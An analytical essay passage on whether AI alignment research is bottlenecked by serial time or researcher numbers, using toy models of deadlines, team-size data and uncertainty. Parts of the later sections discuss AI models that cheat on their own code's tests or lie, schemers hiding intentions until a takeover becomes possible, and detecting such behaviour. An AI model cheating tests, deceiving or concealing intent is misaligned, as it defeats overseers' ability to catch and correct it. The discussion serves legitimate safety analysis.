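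The same caution applies to Soares's claim about generations. If a field trains students in a slightly mistaken concept and those students later replace it, that doesn't prove they had to learn the mistaken concept first. Somebody might have found the better one directly, as Maynard did with the sieve. Testing the claim would require comparing fields that had competing concepts early on with fields that had only one.

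Solved problems are also a biased sample. Suppose people posed a set of problems 50 years ago, half of which take 10 years to solve and half 200. Someone who studied only the solved ones would find an average of 10 years, although the true average is 105. The bias can run the other way when people remember problems mainly because they were hard. Organizers also tend to divide problems that look easy to divide, as Bolan and colleagues did, so successful large collaborations probably make research in general look more divisible than it is. Alignment is still unsolved, and nobody knows which of these samples it resembles.

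### Adding programmers

Fred Brooks famously wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) attributes this to the extra work of coordinating more people. Brooks preferred to have a few highly skilled programmers make most of the changes while the rest of the team supported them.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, looked for this effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They chose 201 active projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, making sure that large teams were well represented, and measured how much code each team changed in successive 42-week periods. With patterns of collaboration held constant, doubling a team's size was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per person.

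Total output therefore still rose by 40 to 56 percent. If the same relationship held over a larger range, ten times as many developers would produce roughly three to four times as much. That is inefficient, but far from Brooks's claim that adding people to a late project makes it later. It doesn't refute Brooks, though, because Gote and colleagues measured changes to code, not delays to late projects. A large team may change more code partly because its members keep rewriting one another's work. Large projects also differ from small ones in ways unrelated to adding people.

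Researchers have disagreed even about whether output per person rises or falls as teams grow. One group at ETH Zurich found that output grew more than proportionally with team size in 104 of 164 projects, while another group found that it grew less than proportionally in all 58 of its projects. The first group had mostly studied small projects and the second large ones, and both thought this explained the disagreement. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Gut and Goldman applied each group's method to the other's projects and found that project size explained only part of the disagreement.

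Differences in measurement mattered more. The first group apparently averaged only the periods when the statistical relationship was strong. Leaving out periods when extra people seemed to make little difference makes the average effect look larger than it was. The second group's results depended heavily on the first few days of each project. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of software development with four data-extraction tools. The main conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the third study's conclusion could change with the choice of tool.

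The software evidence supports diminishing returns, at least for large teams, but doesn't give a reliable figure. It provides almost no information about minimum times, because these projects have no defined end point and a team that changes 50 percent more code in a year won't necessarily reach a particular result any sooner.

### Economists' estimates

Economists have tried to measure diminishing returns to research directly by estimating λ, the exponent that determines how much faster progress becomes when research effort grows. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined estimates from earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2. They saw some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals favour certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the labour it used. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented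 R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.56 for what appears to be the same exponent, several from patent data.

Small differences in λ have large consequences. The software row in the table below is the result from Gote and colleagues converted into the same form, although code is not the same as new ideas.

| Value of λ | Where it comes from | Speed with ten times the effort | Effort needed to halve the time |
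|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest estimate in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 1.3 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.56 | Highest estimate in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 3.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.49 to 0.64 | Implied by Gote and colleagues | 3.1 to 4.4 times | 2.9 to 4.2 times |

If an exponent of 0.2 is right for alignment, a field of 500 people would need to grow to 16,000 to finish in half the time. Funders who could not find that many people would face much the same limit as if the work had a minimum completion time.

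However, there are good reasons not to rely on the 0.2 figure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines the ways economists estimate the formula and finds serious problems with the data. Nobody knows exactly which research contributed to a given advance. To measure the research behind progress in chess programs, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group can grow much faster while a field is new, so the choice affects how productive extra researchers seem to be. Patent counts are also unreliable, because a change in patent law can change them without any change in research.

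Erdil and colleagues suggest that a measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Often no available measure passes this test. The reasonable conclusion is that the data are too poor to show how much research matters, since it would be absurd to conclude that it doesn't matter.

Better data wouldn't settle the argument about serial time. The formula contains no minimum serial time, so fitting it to data can't reveal one. Most of the data also come from research effort that grew gradually, whereas the argument is about a field that suddenly becomes ten times as large with a deadline approaching.

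### Which parts of alignment divide

The mathematical projects partly support Soares's view that observation is easy to divide among researchers and the search for the right concepts is not. The Equational Theories Project fits this view, since its questions were precise enough for a computer to check the answers. Zhang's problem fits less well, because it was highly theoretical but still easy to divide once somebody had found an approach.

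One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which the reader considered unusually serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide. The reader cited the faster pace of technology in wartime but named no specific programme. The reply was that the examples were deliberate, because nobody yet knew how to align a very capable AI even in principle, so engineers had no specification to work from. Once researchers had a workable framework, a great many engineers could help implement and improve it.

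The disagreement is then about whether alignment needs such a framework. Another reader thought that rough methods that work well enough on existing systems might also make slightly more capable systems safe, and that those systems could help make the next ones safe. On that view, most of the work is engineering from the start. Wartime projects would be good evidence for Soares's critics only if some of them had begun before anyone knew in principle how to do the job.

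Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, includes both kinds of work. Once researchers have a method, many of them can apply it to different parts of a system. But another reader suggested that some of the work has to come in order, such as first finding out how to interpret transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The same reader noted that progress can also depend on having better systems to study, rather than on an earlier theory. Small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits contain features that people can't make sense of, while larger networks trained on photographs contain many that they can.

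Soares had a separate reason for thinking that alignment research is hard to divide. In another post he wrote that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time. Each new person with a strong vision of the problem seemed to him to take a new direction, so Yudkowsky's work didn't speed up Christiano's, and the next person to arrive didn't speed up either of them. He guessed that assistants and like-minded colleagues could make one of these people about twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting such people to work together, without success.

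This evidence is more direct than examples from the history of physics, but it comes from one person's experience of a small field. One respondent agreed that the nature of the subject was mostly responsible, but partly blamed the culture of the online forums where much of the research appeared, because people there enjoyed inventing their own formalisms and gained status from it. Universities, by contrast, make it hard to publish work that doesn't build on existing research. If the respondent is right, better incentives could help somewhat, but most of the difficulty would remain.

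### Proposals for dividing theoretical work

Readers who accepted that theory was the bottleneck suggested ways to speed it up. Some would help a single researcher, such as paying experts in higher mathematics to answer questions on call. Another was to form a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1 percent of them would succeed. If each team independently has a 1 percent chance, a hundred teams have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The person who proposed this also guessed, from experience in academia, that only one pair of competent researchers in 200 to 1,000 would share an approach to a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Assembling a hundred good teams might therefore take a long time.

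Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, drew a different conclusion from similar premises in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo for discussion. He thought that the existing teams might not have enough serial time and that the field should therefore pursue more approaches at once. He wanted approaches that would fail for different reasons, so new leaders' tendency to set off in new directions would be an advantage. He also thought organizations should stay small, because they lose focus when they outgrow their managers.

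Kidd thought the main shortage was of research leads, the people who can choose a problem and explain how solving it would reduce the danger. Training programmes could produce many engineers, since ordinary machine-learning tutors could teach them. As evidence, he said that Redwood Research, an alignment organization, had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, had hired five people immediately after one new researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze. These are two anecdotes, but they are consistent and suggest that a lack of money for salaries did not limit either organization.

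Kidd proposed training more leads through close mentoring in groups of peers. Mentors can pass on knowledge they have never written down and steer newcomers away from predictable mistakes. He wanted students to learn a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it, and said that some MATS students had already usefully criticized their mentors' research. If Soares is right that fields advance when newcomers learn the old concepts and then reject them, such mentoring might shorten each round of this process. The memo gives no estimate of how long it takes to train a lead.

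Extra leads would help more if their approaches differed more in length. Soares imagined that every approach succeeds after 30 years, in which case adding leads achieves nothing. Suppose instead that each approach succeeds after 20 to 40 years, with every length equally likely. One lead then takes 30 years on average. If four leads start together, the first to succeed takes 24 years on average, and with nineteen it takes 21. Leads who start late help much less. Someone who begins ten years after the first lead can't finish before year 30, and by then the first has an even chance of having finished.

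## How a deadline turns steady progress into success or failure

In the argument about serial time, the payoff comes all at once, so a field can make steady progress every year and still have only two possible outcomes, success or failure.

Let A(t) be the progress that alignment researchers have made by time t, R the threshold they have to reach, and D the deadline. Then

payoff = 1 if A(D) ≥ R, and 0 otherwise,

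where 1 means success and 0 means catastrophe. A(t) can rise as smoothly as anyone likes, because the outcome depends only on whether it has reached R on one particular date. Progress made after D, or beyond R, makes no difference.

### One year early, one year late

In Soares's toy model, the four longest pieces of research take 25 serial years each, so a large enough field finishes in year 25. That is a year early if capable AI is 26 years away, but a year late if it is 24 years away, however many researchers there are.

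Soares used these dates to reject an argument he sometimes heard from other researchers, that their work did good overall because it advanced alignment more than it advanced AI capabilities. Suppose such work brings capable AI forward from year 26 to year 24 but also completes all 900 person-years of parallelizable research, which is 90 percent of the total. The four long pieces still take 25 years, so a field of 40 people that would have succeeded now fails.

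This failure would look very much like success until the end. By year 24 the field has done the 900 person-years of other work and 24 years on each of the four long pieces, a total of 996 person-years out of 1,000, but its payoff is still 0. In this model, progress on the slowest necessary piece, 24 years out of 25, is a better measure of A(t) than person-years, because it shows that the field needs another year rather than another four people.

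The value of an extra researcher changes just as abruptly. The table below uses the earlier formula for Soares's model, T = max(25, 1,000/N), with the extra researcher joining at the start.

| Deadline (toy numbers) | Researchers | Alignment finished | Value of one extra year | Value of one extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 26 | 40 | Year 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 26 | 38 | Year 26.3 | 1 | 1 |
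| Year 24 | 40 | Year 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 40 | 24 | Year 41.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Year 20 | 400 | Year 25 | 0 | 0 |

The field with 24 people and a deadline in year 40 is a useful check on the argument. It has far more calendar time than the long pieces need, but it still fails because it is one person short.

The field with 400 people would succeed if it had five more years, but any one of those years is worth nothing by itself. If five governments could each delay capable AI by a year, each delay would change the outcome only if the other four governments also acted. Someone who valued the five delays separately would reject all of them.

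These values are all zero or one only if everybody knows R and D. Uncertainty about either spreads the value over many years and researchers. The step also requires that the deadline does not move, that progress short of the threshold has no value, and that nobody can repair a failure afterwards.

### A date that people might move

Christiano thought that people might recognise the danger and delay deployment. If they are willing to wait w years, the deadline moves from D to D + w. With a deadline in year 24, waiting six months would still end in failure, while waiting one year would be just enough to succeed. Waiting shifts the step between failure and success but doesn't remove it, unless developers would wait as long as the research took, because then there would be no deadline.

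Soares doubted that anyone would wait long. He imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to stop when AI gets close to being dangerous, and he argued that the promise would gain little time. Other groups would make the same discoveries at about the same time, and the field would publish most of the critical ideas before it thought of keeping them secret. Computer security is generally terrible, and excited people would persuade themselves that it was fine to carry on. These are good reasons to expect little from one person's restraint, but weaker reasons to doubt restraint that governments impose on every developer at once. Soares did not quantify any of them.

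His imaginary researcher's second argument doesn't require the deadline to move. The last few years might contain an enormous amount of work, because the best minds would want to study a misaligned artificial mind once one existed, and there would be plenty of money to pay them. If 10,000 people joined for the last three years, they would supply 30,000 person-years, 30 times what the toy model requires. But each long piece of serial work would still advance by only three years, so the late effort would be enough only if the serial part were short.

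### A craft for each generation of AI

The reader who hoped that rough methods could keep one generation of AI safe enough to help with the next found Soares's post convincing only if success means a comprehensive theory of alignment. The reader called such methods a "craft" of alignment and staying ahead in this way "alignment escape velocity". An incomplete craft still keeps today's systems under control and helps to produce the rest of the craft, whereas an incomplete theory may be worth nothing.

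Researchers then have to keep their methods ahead of the most capable AI at every moment, rather than reach R by D. Suppose that a new generation of AI arrives every 24 months. If researchers, with help from the current generation, take 18 months to prepare for the next, they are ready every time. If they take 30 months, they fall six months further behind with each generation, and after four generations they are a whole generation behind. The craft therefore also has a threshold, which is the speed at which researchers must prepare for each new generation. The reader expected that keeping the lead would in practice mean coordinating not to build AI more powerful than anyone knew how to align. The reader also expected AI to take at least a few years to get from the level of a foolish person to that of the great mathematician John von Neumann, and longer still to go far beyond him.

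There is now some direct evidence about whether such methods carry over to larger systems. In August 2026 Anthropic described experiments in which AI agents researched ways to train ten common failures, including deception, out of a language model. Their methods improved the model's safety scores without making it less capable, and did better than ideas from experienced human researchers. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, as the craft view predicts for a single step. However, the agents were correcting failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and the larger model was not capable of killing people if the training failed.

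Another reader agreed that alignment was in trouble if the aim was utopia, but thought there were workable options if the aim was only to avoid extinction. The reply in the thread quoted Yudkowsky, who denies that he is asking for perfection or proof. He would accept a powerful AI that did one decisive piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he wrote. On this account, the threshold R is already about as low as it can be, and Yudkowsky thought that current techniques were not on course to reach it.

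The quotation refutes the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares call everything short of utopia a failure. It is much weaker against the craft view, because a craft that kept people alive through each generation of AI would pass Yudkowsky's test. Whether a craft can do that is a separate question, and the passage gives an answer without an argument. The payoff it describes rises steeply, but not quite in a single step. Yudkowsky thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting from certain death to anything better, and that somebody who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

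### Half a percent for each doubling

A different reader asked Soares for numbers and supplied some. This reader's key variable was the time between the moment when people understand the basic shape of the AI that is coming and the moment when it becomes strongly superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. Each doubling of that time seemed to the reader to be worth something like 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. If g is the value of one doubling, lengthening the interval from L₁ to L₂ years is worth

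g × log₂(L₂/L₁).

The reader's interval begins later than the one in Soares's model, so the two are not strictly comparable. But if we treat both simply as the time available, we can see how different the value of that time is in each case.

| Time available | Value on the graded estimate | Value if the threshold is 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year becomes 2 | 0.5 to 1 percent | 0 |
| 5 years become 10 | 0.5 to 1 percent | 0 |
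| 24 years become 25 | 0.03 to 0.06 percent | 100 percent |
| 25 years become 50 | 0.5 to 1 percent | 0 |

On the graded estimate, extra time always helps, and it helps most when time is shortest. A gain of 1 percent is also not small, since it is worth as much as cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point. But someone who accepted this estimate would give up a year for another benefit worth a tenth of a percent, which would be a terrible trade for someone at year 25 in Soares's model. The reader said as much, and suspected that effects on AI developers' attitudes often matter more than effects on the date.

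The figure is an intuitive estimate, not a calculated one, and other readers questioned what it measures. One thought the interval between understanding what superintelligence consists of and building it was probably negative. People might build it before they understand it, for example if it emerged from a computer program that bred other programs at random and kept the best. Each doubling would then do harm, since an interval of minus three years would become minus six. Another reader wondered whether the interval had already begun, since AI might well turn out to be a very large version of the language models people were then training.

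Many people who work on AI risk hold some form of graded view. The dispute sharpened in 2025 after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone and calls for a worldwide halt. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a bit. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who calls risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7 percent.

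A commenter asked MacAskill how his small measures add up to delaying dangerous AI by decades, or to building one that doesn't kill everyone. In the formula's terms, this asks whether the sum reaches R. MacAskill had read the reply that Yudkowsky and Soares regard present alignment work as insufficient, not irrelevant, meaning that A(D) is above zero but below R. He asked how anybody could be confident of that, given that future researchers may have help from AI and may have bought themselves extra time. Neither question got a satisfactory answer in that exchange, though MacAskill's is harder for people who think catastrophe is almost certain. We can't tell from the step payoff alone which side of the threshold the field is on.

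Each picture fits a different view of where the danger comes from. If it comes from ten unrelated weaknesses, each with a 2 percent chance of causing catastrophe, fixing any one of them lowers the risk by about two percentage points, so partial progress helps immediately. But if it comes from a single weakness that only a finished theory can remove, nine-tenths of the theory doesn't reduce the risk at all. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* bases its all-or-nothing view on a belief of the second kind, that when AI becomes generally intelligent, its abilities rise sharply and its internal workings change so much that every safeguard short of a robust solution fails.

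However, Greenblatt's graded estimate of risk doesn't prove that the payoff is graded. His figure could be right even if success requires crossing a sharp threshold, as long as he doesn't know where the threshold is and more effort makes people more likely to cross it.

### Many deadlines instead of one

The third assumption is that nobody can repair a failure. But if AI becomes more capable gradually, there may be a series of deadlines D₁, D₂, D₃, …, one for each generation of AI, and missing the early ones does limited damage. Suppose missing each of four successive deadlines would destroy 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 100 percent of what people value, respectively. Researchers who miss the first have suffered a bad accident, but they have also learned what went wrong and have three chances left to apply the lesson.

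OpenAI adopted roughly this picture. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in a single sudden jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, public by March 2025, instead describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The company says that in such a world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in use.

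Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, defended the same view against Yudkowsky and Soares. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak (2025) called their thinking too "binary". He expected different skills to pass the human level at different times, and accidents to grow larger well before any AI could kill everyone, so people would have "more than one chance to get it right". In the book's story, an AI becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak did not believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run. He accepted that problems might get worse as systems grow, but thought researchers would see this happening.

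Researchers have already caught AI models misbehaving, without anyone having to die first. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists several cases in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), including one model that cheated on the tests of its own code and two OpenAI models that deceived or lied.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that the important gap is between failures that people can observe and learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". This gap remains even if progress across it is smooth. In the example above, researchers learn about small failures from the first three, but the fourth deadline is still the first of its kind. A supplement to the book compares the problem to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country after trying him out as the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up,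 and an AI that cannot yet win has the same reason to behave.

Barak answered that there would be many Bobs. One would run a town, a later one a province, and a later one a country, and all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly at a stage when they did nothing else perfectly. He thought this was very unlikely, though not impossible. If catastrophe came anyway, he expected it to be because people had "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant thought a new situation might not differ in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

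The most precise objection to Barak was about which failures people would get to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems above capability level 40 can reliably conceal bad intentions, and that a takeover becomes possible at level 100. Every schemer researchers catch would then come from below level 40, and the researchers' methods would have to work all the way to level 100 without another test on a real case. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. The participant who raised this agreed with Barak that researchers would probably be able to study scheming in advance, but questioned how far the results would apply to more capable systems. Barak's position holds only if the two levels are close together or systems keep making visible mistakes between them, and nobody has measured either.

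Visible failures also have to lead to real repairs. One commenter described a cycle in which a company notices a problem, invests too little in fixing it until it begins to hurt the product, and then applies a patch that makes the problem rarer but harder to detect. The company can then use the model again, so it builds a larger one. Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change his critics' minds. One wanted failure rates near zero on tasks that models can already do, such as never deleting a user's whole codebase. Another warned that this test would mislead people, who would feel they were making progress as the rate fell even if the cause remained. The test is still useful, because a developer that fails it has not repaired even the failures it can see. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which takes a more optimistic view, reports that more capable models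 have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Even if every failure teaches the right lesson, researchers need time to learn it. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from a series in which staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views, points out that continuous progress can still be fast. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and a company can predict a change that large without being able to manage it. The response adds that AI may become able to solve alignment and able to cause a catastrophe at different capability thresholds, but nobody knows how far apart those thresholds are or whether they differ at all.

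The time between the first serious accident and the first possible catastrophe matters because finding the cause of a failure and testing a remedy must partly be done in sequence. Barak cited a trend in which the length of the tasks that AI can do quadruples every year, which he thought would leave useful gaps between one level of danger and the next. If the system that could cause a catastrophe can do tasks 64 times as long as the system that caused the accident, researchers have three years between the two at that rate, or two years if task length grows eightfold a year. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one, which would shorten a two-year gap to between five and eight months. If a thorough repair takes a year, it would then not be ready when the more dangerous system arrives.

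## How uncertainty softens the cut-off and long chains of stages sharpen it

In the argument about serial time, the outcome jumps from failure to success at a single point, but nobody knows where that point is. Estimates of how much research alignment needs are guesses, and forecasts of when dangerously capable AI will arrive differ by decades. An extra year or an extra researcher therefore has only some chance of changing the outcome, and that chance depends heavily on what people know about the research and the deadline.

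### Problems of unknown difficulty

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), by Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses how to choose between problems when nobody knows how hard they are. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, creating a superintelligent machine and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well, whereas we don't know the cost of fusion even to within a factor of ten.

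He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty. People who spend that much on it solve it completely, and people who spend any less get nothing. The difficulty is therefore the same thing as the threshold R. (Cotton-Barratt called it D, the letter already in use here for the deadline.)

If we have little idea what R is, it seems about as likely to lie between 100 and 200 person-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. Cotton-Barratt's simplest model treats every doubling within a plausible range as equally likely to contain R. Let x be the bottom of the range and y the top. On a logarithmic scale every doubling has the same length, so ln R, the natural logarithm of R, is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln x and ln y. The chance that z person-years are enough is the share of this interval that lies below ln z:

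chance of success = (ln z − ln x) / (ln y − ln x) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose x is 100 person-years and y is 10,000. Then 1,000 person-years give a 50 percent chance of success (ln 10 / ln 100), and each doubling adds about 15 percentage points (ln 2 / ln 100).

| Person-years so far (toy numbers) | Chance that they are enough | Value of the next one, as seen from the start | Value of the next one if the work so far has failed |
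|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.22 points | 0.22 points |
| 400 | 30 percent | 0.054 points | 0.078 points |
| 1,000 | 50 percent | 0.022 points | 0.043 points |
| 5,000 | 85 percent | 0.004 points | 0.029 points |
| 9,000 | 98 percent | 0.002 points | 0.105 points |

The third column is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), the slope of the curve. The last column is 1/(z × ln(y/z)), because people who have worked for z person-years without success can rule out every difficulty below z. After 9,000 person-years of failure, the next one looks more valuable than it did after 400, but only because the model caps the difficulty at 10,000. Researchers in that position should probably doubt the cap before concluding that they are close.

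Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which puts no upper limit on a problem's difficulty. After z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, which keeps falling as z grows. A larger constant α makes very difficult problems less likely. He could see no way to find α by reasoning alone and hoped to estimate it from solved problems, though these are a biased sample. Even this model assumes that every problem can be solved, and some are impossible.

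The range of 100 to 10,000 person-years is too narrow to represent deep uncertainty about the difficulty. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggested that no tenfold range should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the difficulty, but every tenfold range within this one has a 50 percent chance. To pass the test, the range would have to run from 100 to about 215,000 person-years, and each doubling would then add 9 percentage points instead of 15.

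A smooth curve of this kind describes what people should expect beforehand. If R is 3,000, the first 2,999 person-years achieve nothing by themselves, although each may have been a sensible bet at the time. By contrast, in a field with many separate problems, solving one can be useful while the others remain open. Cotton-Barratt extended the logarithmic rule to such fields in a later article. That version suits the view that AI is dangerous because of many unrelated weaknesses, but not the view that only a finished theory can remove the danger.

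### What people already know about the work

The logarithmic rule can fail when people know something important about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part of difficulty 1,000. The total can't be less than 1,000, and much of the probability may be concentrated just above it.

Suppose the problem in the table also requires 1,000 person-years of routine work. The total is then between 1,100 and 11,000 person-years, and the chance that z is enough is ln((z − 1,000)/100) / ln 100. Going from 500 to 1,000 person-years adds nothing to the chance of success, whereas it added 15 points without the routine work. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 50 points, and from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 24. A funder who applied the logarithmic rule would greatly overvalue the early work in isolation and undervalue continuing.

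Knowledge can also concentrate the probability at the top of the range. If people already have a slow method that is certain to work, with difficulty 100,000, but might find a quicker one, the chance of success rises gradually until the resources used approach 100,000 and then jumps. For alignment, such a method would help only if researchers could complete it before the deadline.

A known minimum completion time has the same effect, but it concentrates the probability of success by date instead of by total person-years. If 400 researchers spend 20 years on the original problem, without the routine work, they do 8,000 person-years, and the logarithmic rule gives them a 95 percent chance of success. But if the work includes 25 serial years, their chance is zero, and it would still be zero with 4,000 researchers.

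Nobody knows the minimum completion time of alignment research, though. Suppose that it lies between 5 and 50 years, that it is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, and that the field already has all the people it can use. A deadline in year 10 then gives a 30 percent chance of success, a deadline in year 20 gives 60 percent and a deadline in year 40 gives 90 percent. This curve is as smooth as Cotton-Barratt's, but only extra years, not extra researchers, move the field along it. Critics are right that the sharp cut-off is unrealistic, but this doesn't refute the claim that time can matter more than effort.

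### The value of a year when the deadline is unknown

An extra year changes the outcome only if researchers would otherwise have missed the deadline by a year or less, so the value of that year is the probability of such a near miss. For small changes in time, the value per year is the probability density of slack at zero, where researchers only just meet the deadline.

Suppose that alignment certainly takes 25 years but the deadline is uncertain.

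| Deadline equally likely at any time in (toy numbers) | Chance of success | Value of one extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Years 10 to 40 | 50 percent | 3.3 points |
| Years 24 to 26 | 50 percent | 50 points |
| Years 1 to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Years 30 to 60 | 100 percent | 0 |

Two people who both expect an even chance of success can therefore disagree by a factor of fifteen about the value of an extra year, so we can't infer how much someone should value extra time just from how worried they are about AI.

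A long delay can be valuable even when a shorter one would not help. If the deadline lies between years 1 and 10, adding one year, or even fifteen, does not raise the chance of success. Adding twenty years moves the deadline to between years 21 and 30 and gives a 56 percent chance of success.

Uncertainty can make acting alone easier to justify. Five governments that could each delay AI by a year had no reason to act alone when everybody knew the field was exactly five years short. If they know only that the deadline lies between years 10 and 30, the field already has a 25 percent chance of finishing in time, and each government's delay adds 5 percentage points whatever the others do.

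The finishing date may also be uncertain. With a deadline between years 24 and 26, an extra year adds 50 points to the chance of success if the research certainly takes 25 years, but only 5 points if it is equally likely to take any time from 15 to 35 years. Uncertainty can also make extra time more valuable. With a deadline between years 1 and 10, an extra year adds nothing if the research certainly takes 25 years, but about 1.2 points if it might take anything from 5 to 50.

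These figures apply if the two dates are unrelated, but the dates may well move together. If alignment researchers need to study the most capable AI systems, anything that brings those systems forward may also bring the research forward. Suppose the deadline could fall anywhere between years 10 and 40, but alignment always finishes within two years of it, early or late, with every gap equally likely. One extra year before the deadline would then raise the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 75%, even though the deadline itself is uncertain by 30 years. Wide disagreement about when capable AI will arrive therefore doesn't show that a single year matters little.

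### Why a long chain is easier to predict

Proofreading is one of Cotton-Barratt's examples of work with predictable difficulty. We can estimate the time for one page moderately well and the time for a 100,000-word book quite well, because slow and quick pages tend to cancel out. Similarly, the finishing date of a long chain of research stages can be easier to predict than the date of a single breakthrough.

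Suppose that a piece of research has k stages in a fixed order and takes 25 years on average. Each stage is a search that depends on luck, with the same chance of ending in any month. The total time then follows what mathematicians call an Erlang distribution, after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone traffic. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing by year t is

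1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where m = k × t/25.

Here m is the expected number of successes in t years if researchers never ran out of stages, and the formula gives the chance of at least k successes.

| Deadline (toy numbers) | Chance with 1 stage | Chance with 4 stages | Chance with 25 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 33 percent | 8 percent | Almost 0 |
| Year 20 | 55 percent | 40 percent | 16 percent |
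| Year 30 | 70 percent | 71 percent | 84 percent |
| Year 40 | 80 percent | 88 percent | Over 99 percent |

The average total time is 25 years in every column, but moving the deadline from year 20 to year 30 adds far more to the chance of success when there are more stages. A single search may succeed within a month or take decades, but researchers would need repeated luck to finish 25 searches early. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is 25/√k years for k stages, which is 25 years with one stage, 12.5 with four and 5 with twenty-five. If the deadline is in year 25, an extra year adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success with one stage, 3.1 with four and 8.0 with twenty-five.

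A long chain of stages therefore lowers the chance of success when the deadline is early and raises it when the deadline is late. With a deadline in year 10, a field that needs one breakthrough has a one in three chance of finishing in time, while a field that needs 25 smaller ones has almost no chance.

None of this shows that time matters more than people. If every stage is a matter of luck, doubling the number of independent searchers halves the average total time to 12.5 years. With a deadline in year 20, that raises the chance of success from 16 percent to over 99 percent for the chain of 25 stages, but only from 55 to 80 percent for the single stage. Anything that shortens the average stage has a larger effect in a long chain, though hiring may or may not shorten it.

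The calculation also assumes that we know how long the average stage takes. Suppose instead that the 25 stages might take an average of six months, a year or eighteen months each, with equal probability. Moving the deadline from year 20 to year 30 now raises the chance of success from just under 40 percent to 67 percent, much as it does with four stages. Good and bad luck in separate stages tend to cancel out, but misjudging how hard the whole subject is throws off the estimate for every stage in the same direction.

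Unequal stages also soften the cut-off. Cotton-Barratt warned that almost all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, in which case progress on the other parts is little help in predicting when the work will end. The last few questions in the Equational Theories Project are an example. If one stage takes half of the 25 years on average and 24 small stages share the rest, the total varies about as much as in a chain of four equal stages.

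The softer curves seem more realistic for alignment, because researchers have no agreed list of the stages and no record of how long similar ones took. Someone could still believe that success requires many stages and that a sharp cut-off exists, but they would have to spread their probability over many possible places for it.

### What the forecasts measure

The deadline is when AI becomes capable of causing catastrophe. Most forecasters predict some other milestone, which could come before or after it.

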